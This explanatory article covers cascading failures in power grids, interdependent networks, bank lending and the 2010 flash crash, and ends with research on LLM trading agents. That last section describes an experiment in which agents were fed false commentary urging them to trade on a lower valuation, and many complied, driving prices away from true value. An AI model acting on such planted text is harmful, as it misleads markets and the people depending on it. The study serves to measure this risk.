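# Cascading failure: power grids, financial markets and systemic risk from AI

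## What a cascading failure is, and how the 2003 blackout spread

A cascading failure is a chain of failures in which each one makes the next more likely, for example by putting more strain on the parts still working. The idea comes from reliability engineering and network science, which use it to explain large blackouts, and economists use a similar idea to explain how one bank's default can ruin others. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have since applied it to the claims that AI systems may fail together, that AI makes critical infrastructure more fragile, and that many modest harms could add up to a collapse. These claims describe quite different things, only some of which an engineer would call cascades.

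In a cascade, one failure causes another. A power line drops out, its current moves to neighbouring lines, and one of those overheats. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail because of one shared cause and need not affect each other, as when a lightning strike knocks out two circuits on the same tower. Both produce correlated failures, meaning failures that coincide more often than they would if the parts were independent, so a list of what failed and when may not show which type occurred. The difference matters because isolating the parts from each other will stop a cascade but won't remove a shared cause. A system can also weaken slowly. It may go years without a failure while reserves shrink and maintenance slips, until a shock it would once have absorbed brings it down.

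The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 had elements of all three. It cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand in eight American states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

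### Load, capacity and the N-1 rule

Load is what a part is carrying, and capacity is the most it can carry before it fails. Heat usually sets the limit for an overhead power line, because a loaded line warms, expands and sags towards whatever is beneath it. Wind cools the line, so its capacity varies with the weather. FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio where the blackout began, had calculated the summer emergency ratings of many of its lines assuming a wind of 6.3 feet per second, but on the afternoon of the blackout the wind around parts of Akron was 2 feet per second or less.

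When a line, a generator or a customer's equipment has a problem, protective devices automatically disconnect it, which engineers call a trip. A trip protects the equipment, but the load immediately shifts to every other available path. Operators have little control over how the load is distributed, because alternating current divides among all the connected routes according to their impedance (roughly, their resistance to the flow), and the devices that could steer it were too expensive for general use.

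In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled if it has little slack and each step follows the last so fast that nobody can pause, improvise or substitute something else. A power grid fits this description well, since generators must produce electricity at the instant customers use it.

Grid operators' main defence is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single element, including the most important one. After a failure, operators must also work out what the worst next failure would be and adjust the system within 30 minutes to withstand it. The rule therefore assumes that serious failures will happen one at a time, at least half an hour apart. A shared cause can make several elements fail at once, and some areas do guard against the simultaneous loss of two lines that share a tower.

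### Two hours in Ohio

The afternoon was warm, but demand did not set a record. At 13:31 Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generating unit on the shore of Lake Erie, tripped offline, so FirstEnergy had to import more power into Cleveland and Akron.

At 14:14 the software in FirstEnergy's control room that alerted operators, by sound and on screen, when a line tripped or passed a limit stalled. At 14:41 the server running it failed, and the system, as designed, moved every program to a backup server, including the stalled one. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the operators that the alarms were working. Nothing in the system signaled that the alarms had failed, so the operators took the silence to mean that all was well.

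Operators in a second control room, at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have caught the problem. MISO oversaw reliability across the region, using software that estimated the state of the grid and tested it against possible failures. Shortly after noon, a MISO analyst turned off the software's automatic five-minute cycle to fix an error, then forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. Because of this and later data problems, the software was of little use until 16:04.

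Meanwhile the lines were going. FirstEnergy's main routes ran at 345 kilovolts (kV), with a weaker local network at 138 kV beneath them.

| Time of final trip | Line | Load as a share of rating | What tripped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin, 345 kV | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper, 345 kV | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton, 345 kV | 93% (emergency rating) | Contact with a tree |
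| 16:05:55 | Dale-West Canton, 138 kV | 160 to 180% (normal rating) | Overload, then sag into a tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star, 345 kV | Above 120% | Relay reacting to overload |

None of the lines in the top three rows was carrying more than its emergency rating, and at 44% of its rating Harding-Chamberlin would hardly have sagged. They tripped because trees had grown into the space that FirstEnergy should have kept clear. The industry's reliability body, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), counted these trips as non-random, common-mode failures. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) puts the chance of losing all three lines within about half an hour as extremely small when rights-of-way are clear and the weather is calm. But each loss also pushed more current onto the surviving lines, which heated and sagged a little closer to the branches, so a cascade had already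 begun during the common-cause failure.

According to the Task Force's modelling, the lines still met the N-1 rule at 15:05, just before Harding-Chamberlin tripped. FirstEnergy then had 30 minutes to make the system safe again, but Hanna-Juniper tripped in the twenty-seventh minute. Having the full 30 minutes would not have helped much, because nobody at FirstEnergy knew that the period had begun.

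After the large lines failed, power for Cleveland and Akron shifted onto the 138-kV network. From 15:39 onwards, sixteen of these lines failed in a textbook series of overloads, with each loss raising the load on the others. American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility, had called at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a trip on the Star-South Canton line, and a FirstEnergy operator replied that he had no alarm and saw no problem. At 15:56, FirstEnergy's control room staff still thought the trouble was elsewhere, saying "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

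Operators can shed load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest. The investigators calculated that dropping 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped would have averted the wider blackout. That was about an eighth of the demand FirstEnergy was serving at three o'clock. The company had no automatic scheme for shedding load, and its operators did not try to do it by hand.

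### Seven minutes across the Northeast

No tree touched Sammis-Star. A protective relay disconnected it, and the relay worked exactly as engineers had set it to work.

An impedance relay divides voltage by current to get the line's apparent impedance. A short circuit raises the current and lowers the voltage, so the apparent impedance falls, and the relay trips the line if it drops below a set value. But a badly overloaded line in a region of weak voltage also has high current and low voltage, so its apparent impedance is much the same. The zone 3 settings, which did the most to spread the blackout, reach well beyond the relay's own line. They are a backup in case equipment nearer to a distant fault does not respond, and the relay normally waits only a second or two before acting on them.

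In the five minutes after the Sammis-Star line tripped, another thirteen important lines in Ohio and Michigan tripped on zone 3 relays or on others set to behave like them. Each relay was protecting its own line, but the Task Force called them the common mode of failure that sped the blackout's spread. It estimated that without them, an overloaded line might have held for 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something, as Dale-West Canton had done. The grid might then have taken between 15 minutes and an hour to deteriorate, perhaps long enough for someone to notice and shed load. This estimate comes from a model and the investigators hedged it, but it is hard to dispute that the relays reduced the time available to respond.

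Until about 16:09, the grid settled again after each loss. Then, between 16:10:36 and 16:10:39, the lines across Michigan tripped, followed by the last large line joining Cleveland to Pennsylvania. Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland could now draw outside power only through Ontario. A surge swept around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, peaked at 3,700 MW on the Michigan border, and reversed direction within about a second. By 16:10:45, the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. It was short of generation, and it split into smaller islands. The cascade was over by 16:13. More than 508 generating units shut down in all, 84% of them after the islands had formed. Their protection was also local, and many had settings that nobody had coordinated with the automatic load shedding meant to rescue an island, so they disconnected while the island was short of power.

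The cascade stopped because disturbances weaken with distance and because the denser, higher-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed the power swings. Decisions made that afternoon had little to do with it. Most of New England survived as an electrical island because its generation happened to nearly match its demand. Québec was barely affected because it connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which do not readily pass on such swings.

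### Why the investigators blamed organisations

NERC attributed the blackout to things that people and companies had failed to do, rather than to a software bug and some trees. It remarked that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose." Its investigators counted something as a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it, and the causes together had to be enough to produce the blackout. FirstEnergy had no means of detecting that its alarm system had failed, did not routinely test whether its grid could withstand the next failure, and let trees grow too close to its lines. MISO was using out-of-date data to monitor the grid in real time.

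Many organisations shared the blame with FirstEnergy for the failure to keep trees clear of the lines. A study commissioned for the inquiry found that the company's five-year cycle of tree clearance was within ordinary industry practice, and NERC had no standard for clearances. In August 1996, lines had sagged into untrimmed trees and helped to black out much of the American West. Inquiries then had recommended better clearance, but NERC admitted that it had no systematic way of checking whether anyone had acted on such recommendations. The grid had also been weakening slowly, in a way that no control-room alarm would have detected. The Task Force noted that for 10 to 15 years utilities had met rising demand by working existing lines harder, with no major new transmission projects.

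### The Iberian blackout of 2025

The failures described so far were caused by too much load. The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 happened in almost the opposite way. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by a 49-member panel for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, explains how.

Reactive power is the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. Supplying it raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb it, while lightly loaded ones produce it. In the half hour before the blackout, the Spanish and French operators damped oscillations on the grid with measures that also lightened the load on the lines. This raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits at first.

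At 12:32:57 generators in Granada producing 355 MW disconnected. They had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage climbed further. Another 727 MW tripped in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces a second later. Each disconnection left fewer generators absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage on those that remained until they tripped too. Small rooftop solar units also disconnected, so the local networks drew more power from the main grid. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

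Several conditions had left the system little room for voltage to rise. Spain allowed its 400-kV network to run as high as 435 kV, close to the level at which generators disconnect, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. Operators had to manually connect the shunt reactors that lower voltage, and at 12:32 only about 58% of that capacity was in use. ENTSO-E names no single root cause, and this evidence supports that judgment.

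Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Cutting customers off would have been the remedy in Ohio, but in Spain it removed demand that was absorbing reactive power, which tended to push the voltage even higher. Any trip that worsens the condition that caused it can start a cascade, even without an overload. A safeguard designed for one such feedback loop may be useless or harmful in another.

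### Rules with penalties

The Spanish inquiry also found that some protection settings diverged from the applicable requirements, and that conventional generators faced no economic consequence if they fell short on voltage control. The United States had a similar problem in 2003, when NERC's standards, including the N-1 rule, were voluntary. NERC identified seven violations in the run-up to the blackout but had no power to punish them. The Task Force made 46 recommendations, and its top priority was for Congress to make the standards mandatory.

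Congress made grid reliability standards mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The first enforceable standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. One of them required utilities to keep trees away from high-voltage lines.

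## How cascades are modelled in power grids and banking systems

An operator who follows the N-1 rule knows whether the grid can survive its next failure, but not how far the damage would spread if it couldn't. Engineers, physicists and economists use models to study that spread. They set a rule for how one failure affects the other parts, knock something out, and count what still works when the failures stop. The models differ mainly in whether a failed part shifts its load to other parts, deprives them of a service they need, or causes them a financial loss.

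### Load sharing

Suppose ten identical lines share a total load equally. A line trips if its load exceeds 10, and the surviving lines then share the same total. The table gives the load on each surviving line.

| Lines lost | Total load of 80 | Total load of 92 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 10.2 (all trip) |
| 2 | 10.0 | |
| 3 | 11.4 (all trip) | |

At a total load of 80, the ten lines can lose two of their number, which leaves the other eight exactly at capacity, but they collapse when a third fails. At 92, a load only 15% higher, they collapse at the first failure. The N-1 rule in this example means keeping the total load at or below 90, which is what nine lines can carry.

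Real lines are not identical. If two of the ten can carry only 8.5 and the total load is 80, losing one of the stronger lines raises the load on each of the rest to 8.9. The two weak lines trip, which raises the load on each of the remaining seven to 11.4 and trips them too. *Cascading failures in interdependent systems under a flow redistribution model* (Zhuang, Arenas and Yağan, 2017) analyses the general case, in which load and spare capacity vary at random from line to line. In its model, the final collapse was always abrupt, although smaller waves of failure sometimes came first and might serve as a warning.

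Current in a real grid divides according to impedance, so equal sharing will not predict a particular blackout. But equal sharing does allow a failure to affect distant lines, unlike models that pass failures only between neighbours. Outages do spread to distant lines in practice. In *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) mapped 14 years of outages at one North American utility. In 60% of the steps within a cascade, the next outage was neither on the same line nor on a neighbouring one, and half of the steps covered more than 100 miles.

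Modellers also have to choose the order in which overloaded lines trip, which affects the size of the simulated blackouts. Some simulations trip one line at a time and recalculate the flows after each. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) reports that these simulations produce blackouts of every size, with larger ones steadily rarer, whereas simulations that trip all the overloaded lines at once tend to produce either small or very large blackouts. The review cautions that such models show how systems could behave but do not precisely predict the behaviour of any particular system.

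### The propagation rate

A branching process ignores the wires and only counts failures. Each failure leads to a random number of further failures, and the average of that number is the propagation rate, r. One failure leads on average to r more, those lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below one, the expected total, including the original failure, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If each failure causes r others on average, the expected total from one initial failure is 1 + r + r² + …, which comes to 2 failures at r = 0.5, 10 at r = 0.9 and 100 at r = 0.99. When r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can keep growing until no parts are left to fail. These totals are averages, and many cascades stop after the first failure. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, as is usually assumed, about 41% of failures cause no others even at r = 0.9.

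Ian Dobson, an electrical engineer now at Iowa State University, and several colleagues have estimated r from utilities' outage logs. The logs give the time of each outage but not which outage caused which, so the researchers group the outages by timing. A gap of more than an hour starts a new cascade, since operators have usually finished responding by then, and a gap of more than a minute starts a new stage within the cascade. The researchers then divide the number of outages in each stage by the number in the previous stage to get the propagation rate for that step.

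Dobson and Carreras estimated the average number of further outages that each line outage causes at the next step of a cascade, using 8,864 outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years (*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events in electric power transmission systems*, 2010). The average rate was 0.29, so each initial outage led to about 1.4 outages in total, counting itself. But the rate rose from 0.18 at the first step to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68, then levelled off at roughly 0.75, at which an outage leads on average to four, counting itself. Most initial outages therefore cause no others, but the few cascades that survive the first steps are much more likely to continue. Dobson and Carreras calculated that lowering the rate at an early stage prevents more long cascades than lowering it later.

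Of the 6,687 cascades in the 14-year data, 84% ended after the first stage, but estimates of propagation vary with the weather. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) classed about a fifth of the cascades as weather-related and found an average propagation rate of 0.55 for those, against 0.13 for the others. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data* (Dobson, 2018) later used the same data to put the chance that a cascade reaches ten or more stages at 0.5% overall and 3.7% during storms.

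Some of that difference may come from storms damaging lines independently. A storm can bring down five unrelated lines within an hour, and the timing method will count them as one cascade. Ren and Dobson (2008) had already warned in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation in an Electric Power System* that an earlier outage in the model need not have caused the later ones. Across all weather the error seems small, since independent outages wrongly counted as propagation make up an estimated 4 to 6% of the total. It is probably larger in storms, so the figure of 0.55 combines outages caused by the storm with outages caused by earlier outages, in unknown proportions.

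The same records contain correlated failures that occur before a cascade could develop. About 8.4% of the initial events involved two outages within about a minute of each other, compared with at most 0.2% if lines failed independently. More than half of these pairs were adjacent lines, and one likely reason is that equipment at a shared substation disconnects both for certain faults. Multiplying the separate probabilities of two line failures would therefore badly underestimate the chance of losing both.

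### Why large blackouts dominate the risk

The probability of a blackout falls slowly with its size, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. If outages were independent, very large blackouts would almost never happen. The tail often resembles a power law, in which the chance of an event larger than x is proportional to x raised to the power −α. The smaller the tail index α, the heavier the tail.

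In *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, Ahmad and Dobson (2025) estimated this index for the cost of outages at five American distribution utilities, which run the local lines to homes and businesses. It ranged from 0.73 to 1.47. At the utility with an index of 0.75, events costing at least ten times as much were only about 5.6 times rarer, so the larger events contributed more to the expected cost. When the index is one or less, a pure power law has no finite average. Real costs have a ceiling because a blackout can affect only so many people, but at four of the five utilities, estimating the average cost of a large blackout would have required at least a hundred times as many events as estimating the average logarithm of the cost equally reliably. Ahmad and Dobson therefore advise against measures of extreme risk that depend on average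 cost.

*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) found that large blackouts in the records for the western North American high-voltage grid carried more risk than medium-sized ones, even though they were less frequent.

A power law in blackout sizes is consistent with grids operating close to a propagation rate of one, because a branching process at exactly that rate produces a power law. The chance of more than n failures then falls roughly as one over the square root of n, as *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) explains. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) argued from 15 years of North American data that grids may move toward this rate on their own. Rising demand would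 increase load, and blackouts would prompt upgrades that reduce it again. Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, examined 19 years of data and questioned this account, partly because the number of blackouts varied with the season and the gaps between them did not follow the expected distribution.

Dobson and Carreras ran a branching process with the rates they had measured for the first four steps and a rate of 0.75 for every later step, and it produced an approximate power law up to about 100 outages. Storms can also produce a heavy tail by damaging many local lines at once. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages in large events* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) found a heavy tail in the number of outages per event in data from a utility in the north-eastern United States, where the largest event had 1,540 outages.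 A heavy tail is good evidence that rare, large events account for much of the risk, but it does not establish that those events were cascades.

The rate of 0.29 is an average over years of mostly ordinary operation, so it is not reassuring when a grid is under stress. The rate in northern Ohio just before the 2003 blackout must have been far higher.

### Networks that depend on each other

A power station needs control signals, and the computers that send them need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models this mutual dependence very simply, as two networks with the same number of nodes. Random links connect the nodes within each network, with an average of k links per node. Each node in one network also depends on a single partner in the other.

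In this model of two linked networks, a node works only if its partner in the other network works and it still belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own. Some nodes are removed at random from one network, which disables their partners in the other. Each network may then break into pieces. Nodes outside the main cluster fail, and so do their partners, which may cut off more nodes. The process repeats until nothing changes. The model leaves out overload, so failure spreads only through disconnection and dependence.

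Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and S the share still working at the end. For one network on its own,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

where the expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link into the main cluster. In the coupled system a node needs such a link in both networks, so

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

In a single network, the working share S shrinks smoothly to zero as p falls to 1/k. In the coupled system, S drops suddenly from 1.256/k to zero when p falls to about 2.455/k. The jump comes from the squared term. When the surviving cluster is small, the chance of being connected to it in both networks is much smaller still, so the cluster cannot sustain itself.

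With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a main cluster until 75% of its nodes are gone, but two coupled networks collapse once the initial damage exceeds about 39%. At that point, the share of working nodes drops abruptly from 31% to zero. A single network with the same initial damage would still have about 54% of its nodes working. Coupled networks with an average of fewer than about 2.46 links per node cannot hold together even without initial damage.

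Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, make a single network more robust to random failure because random damage usually misses them. But in the coupled model, a wider spread of links per node makes networks more fragile, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner that fails early.

This mechanism has something in common with the branching process. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin, 2025) describes how, at the point of collapse, each failing node initially brings down one other on average, a propagation rate of one. The damage then grows slowly for a long time before it accelerates. Valdez and colleagues suggest that a small effort during this slow stage could stop the cascade, provided somebody notices it.

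Engineers objected that the model leaves out the reason for connecting a control network to a grid. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) uses a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, in which power flows shift after each failure and overloaded lines disconnect. The researchers connected varying shares of the nodes to a communication network. Every simulated minute, a control centre used this network to read the flows and order the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloads.

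They then disabled 5% of the nodes and compared three designs. In the first, batteries kept the communication nodes running through any power failure. In the second, a communication node could lose power, with a probability equal to the share of local demand that had been cut off. More coupling made the grid more robust in both designs, because the control centre could detect and correct more of the overloads. More coupling made the grid less robust in the third design, which added the rule that losing a communication node immediately disabled the generation and demand at the matching power node.

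Coupling a power grid to a communication network can still be harmful when the model includes realistic power flows. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, also modelled the flows, but assumed that a power node fails when it loses its control node. After a failure, the coupled grid served much less demand than an isolated one. A simple scheme for cutting demand could not cope with initial failures larger than 10% of the network, so they had to design one that gave priority to keeping the control nodes powered. The disagreement with Buldyrev and colleagues is therefore largely about whether losing a control node disables the power node it serves. The link mostly brings benefits if the power node can keep running without instructions, but otherwise it gives failures another way to spread.

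Korkali and colleagues consider the assumption of immediate failure unrealistic, because engineers normally provide backup power and design against such failures. Parandehgheibi and colleagues defend the assumption for a grid already under stress, where generators that lose their control signals may soon trip. The loss of FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003 falls between these two cases. The stalled alarm software did not itself trip any lines, but it left operators without the information they needed to intervene.

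Coupling can also help by sharing load, but it can let a failure spread further. In the earlier example, ten lines carried 92 units. If they are connected to a second set of ten carrying only 60, and half the load of any failed line goes to the other set, as the model of Zhuang and colleagues allows, the first loss raises the load on the nine surviving lines in the busy set to 9.7 each, so they hold. A second loss raises the load on the remaining eight to 10.3 each, and they trip. All 152 units then fall on the second set, which can carry only 100, so it collapses too. Without the connection, the busy set would have failed at the first loss, but the second set would have survived.

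### Default among banks

Banks face the same trade-off when they lend to each other. A bank's capital is its assets minus its debts. If its loan losses exceed its capital, it can no longer repay its own lenders in full, and part of the loss passes to them.

Suppose a bank with capital of 4 has lent 20 to other banks, and lenders recover nothing from a borrower that defaults. If it has lent 5 to each of four borrowers, a single default costs it 5 and ruins it. If it has lent 2 to each of ten, two defaults use up its capital and a third ruins it. Spreading the same amount of lending across more borrowers makes this bank safer.

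For the system as a whole the result is less clear, because more links can contain a small shock but spread a larger one further. Suppose that banks form separate groups of five, and each bank lends 5 to every other member of its group. If one fails, the other four fail too, but the damage stops there. If the banks instead form groups of eleven, and each lends 2 to each of the other ten, the failure of one or two banks brings down no others. But if three fail together, each of the other eight loses 6 and fails too.

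Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia, in *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2010), studied this effect in simulations of 1,000 banks with randomly placed loans. As in the example, capital was a fifth of a bank's lending to other banks, so one default could ruin only a bank with four borrowers or fewer. When links were very sparse, failures had few routes to spread, and with somewhat more links they spread often. With many links they rarely spread, but when they did, they brought down almost every bank. Even a dense random network has a handful of banks with few borrowers, and if the first failure reaches enough of them, banks with more borrowers face several defaults at once. Gai and Kapadia called such systems robust yet fragile. Two shocks of the same size could have very different outcomes depending on where they struck.

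In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi found that the most stable banking network depends on the size of the shock. For small shocks, a network in which every bank lends to every other is the most stable, and a ring, in which each bank borrows from just one neighbour, is the least. Once a shock exceeds the banks' combined spare resources, and if the banks owe each other enough, the fully linked network becomes as fragile as the ring, and weakly connected groups of banks are more stable than either. They explain that a failing bank's losses can fall either on other banks or on its outside creditors, such as depositors. Dense links make full use of the other banks' resources, which helps until those run out. In a weakly connected network, the failing bank's outside creditors bear more of the loss,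 so fewer other banks fail.

*Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2014) models organisations that own shares in each other. It distinguishes how much of an organisation the others own from how many of them own shares in it. In the model, contagion was worst at intermediate levels of both, where there were enough links for failures to spread but too few owners to keep each one's loss small. A regulator who pushed banks to diversify might therefore make the system more fragile at first, and safer only after they had diversified further.

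All of these models simplify how banks fail. Lenders usually recover part of what a failed bank owes them, so assuming they lose everything overstates the damage passed directly through loans. Models that consider only loans can also understate the danger. A bank in trouble may sell assets quickly and push down their price, which hurts every other bank that holds them, including those that never lent to it.

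## When many automated systems react alike: the flash crash and shared AI models

Falling prices can spread losses between traders who owe each other nothing. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the flash crash. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down 1,010 points on the day, or about 9%, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). Computers did much of the trading, and they responded to each other's orders faster than people could follow.

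### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

The two regulators responsible, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that September. Their account centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Markets had been volatile all day because of bad economic news from Europe, and there were fewer and fewer offers to buy.

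At 14:32 New York time, an asset manager began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If other traders bought and sold faster, the program sold faster too, even if none of them wanted to keep the contracts.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first buyers. They soon tried to sell the contracts, mostly to one another. In the 14 seconds after 14:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program counted these trades as ordinary volume.

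Meanwhile, buyers withdrew. By 14:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each sale can push the price low enough to set off the next. The safeguard stops trading when such a chain would move the E-Mini by more than six index points, roughly half a percent. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopens with an auction that sets a single starting price. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise.

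The pause applied only to the futures. In the market for individual shares, many firms' trading programs had their own limits and shut down after the sudden fall so that staff could check for errors. Customers' sell orders kept arriving. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 14:40 prices. The exchange's pause had stopped both buyers and sellers and given new orders time to arrive, whereas each firm's pause removed a potential buyer and left the sellers in the market. Like the relays in Ohio, these limits protected the firms that set them and made matters worse for everyone else. In June 2010 the SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares.

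### The dispute over causes

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-Mini trade from that day and the three days before, using records that identified more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 of these as high-frequency traders and a larger group of slower intermediaries as market makers. Together, the two groups never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so the sale was an overload, more than twelve times what they had been willing to hold at once.

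The high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when the market fell. The statistical relationship between their buying and price movements was the same as on the previous three days, while the relationship for market makers changed. High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices fell further, but this required no malfunction or panic. Their usual strategy relied on someone else being ready to take the contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that these correlations show causation. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of the same analysis, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

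The asset manager, Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades had been disruptive, since they made up only about 1% of the day's volume. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that about 250 firms traded E-Minis between 14:00 and 15:00, and that the seller the regulators had singled out kept selling until 14:51. More than half of the 75,000 contracts therefore reached the market after the pause, while prices were recovering. The firm had sold a similar amount within the previous year, over more than five hours, without causing a crash. The size of the sale cannot explain the crash without its speed and the shortage of buyers. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit."

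In 2015, American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash. His program had placed large orders to sell E-Minis and kept moving them so that nobody would accept them. This practice, known as spoofing, made it look as if many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement in 2020. His conviction does not establish how much he contributed to the crash. He had placed similar orders on many other days without a crash, and on 6 May he switched the program off a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall.

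### Why averaging does not remove a shared error

The trading firms of 2010 wrote their own programs, which behaved alike because they had similar aims and limits. Firms that build on the same AI model may also share its mistakes. Because independent errors tend to cancel out, a large group of traders or forecasters can be accurate even if each member is unreliable, but this does not work for errors the members share.

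Suppose that N agents each make an error with variance s (a measure of its typical size, squared), and that the errors of any two agents have correlation c. The average error of the group then has variance

(1 − c)s/N + cs

The formula is the sum of the N individual variances, each s, and the N(N − 1) covariances between agents, each cs, divided by N². As N grows, (1 − c)s/N shrinks towards zero but cs stays the same. The table gives the variance of the average error when s is 1.

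| Number of agents | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.307 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.301 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred agents are only about as reliable as three independent ones, and adding another nine hundred hardly helps.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) applied this formula in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* to trading agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that differed in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they used a regression to remove the part of its trading that responded to the gap, then measured how closely the remainders matched across the 21 possible pairs of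 models.

Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability had more strongly correlated remainders. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010.

These remainders are not necessarily errors. A sensible trader also responds to trends and analysts' views, so two good models might match because both understood the scenario. The weaker models might also be noisier, which would lower their correlations even if they shared just as much. The danger to the market depends on cs, and a more capable model could have a higher c but a lower s. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, but they report only one value of cs for the whole group, which does not show that cs rises with capability. The 21 pairs also come from only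 seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

A second experiment simulated a market in a single asset. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds and fell to 90 two thirds of the way through. The researchers gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents that all used the same model. As the agents' share grew, the price followed the true value more closely. The agents' agreement helped here because their shared view was correct. When all the traders were agents, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for its larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's gap was the largest because it placed the most cautious orders.

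The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower one. As the agents' share of the market grew, the price now moved further from the true value, until the average gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction when the commentary was neutral, but with the false commentary only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

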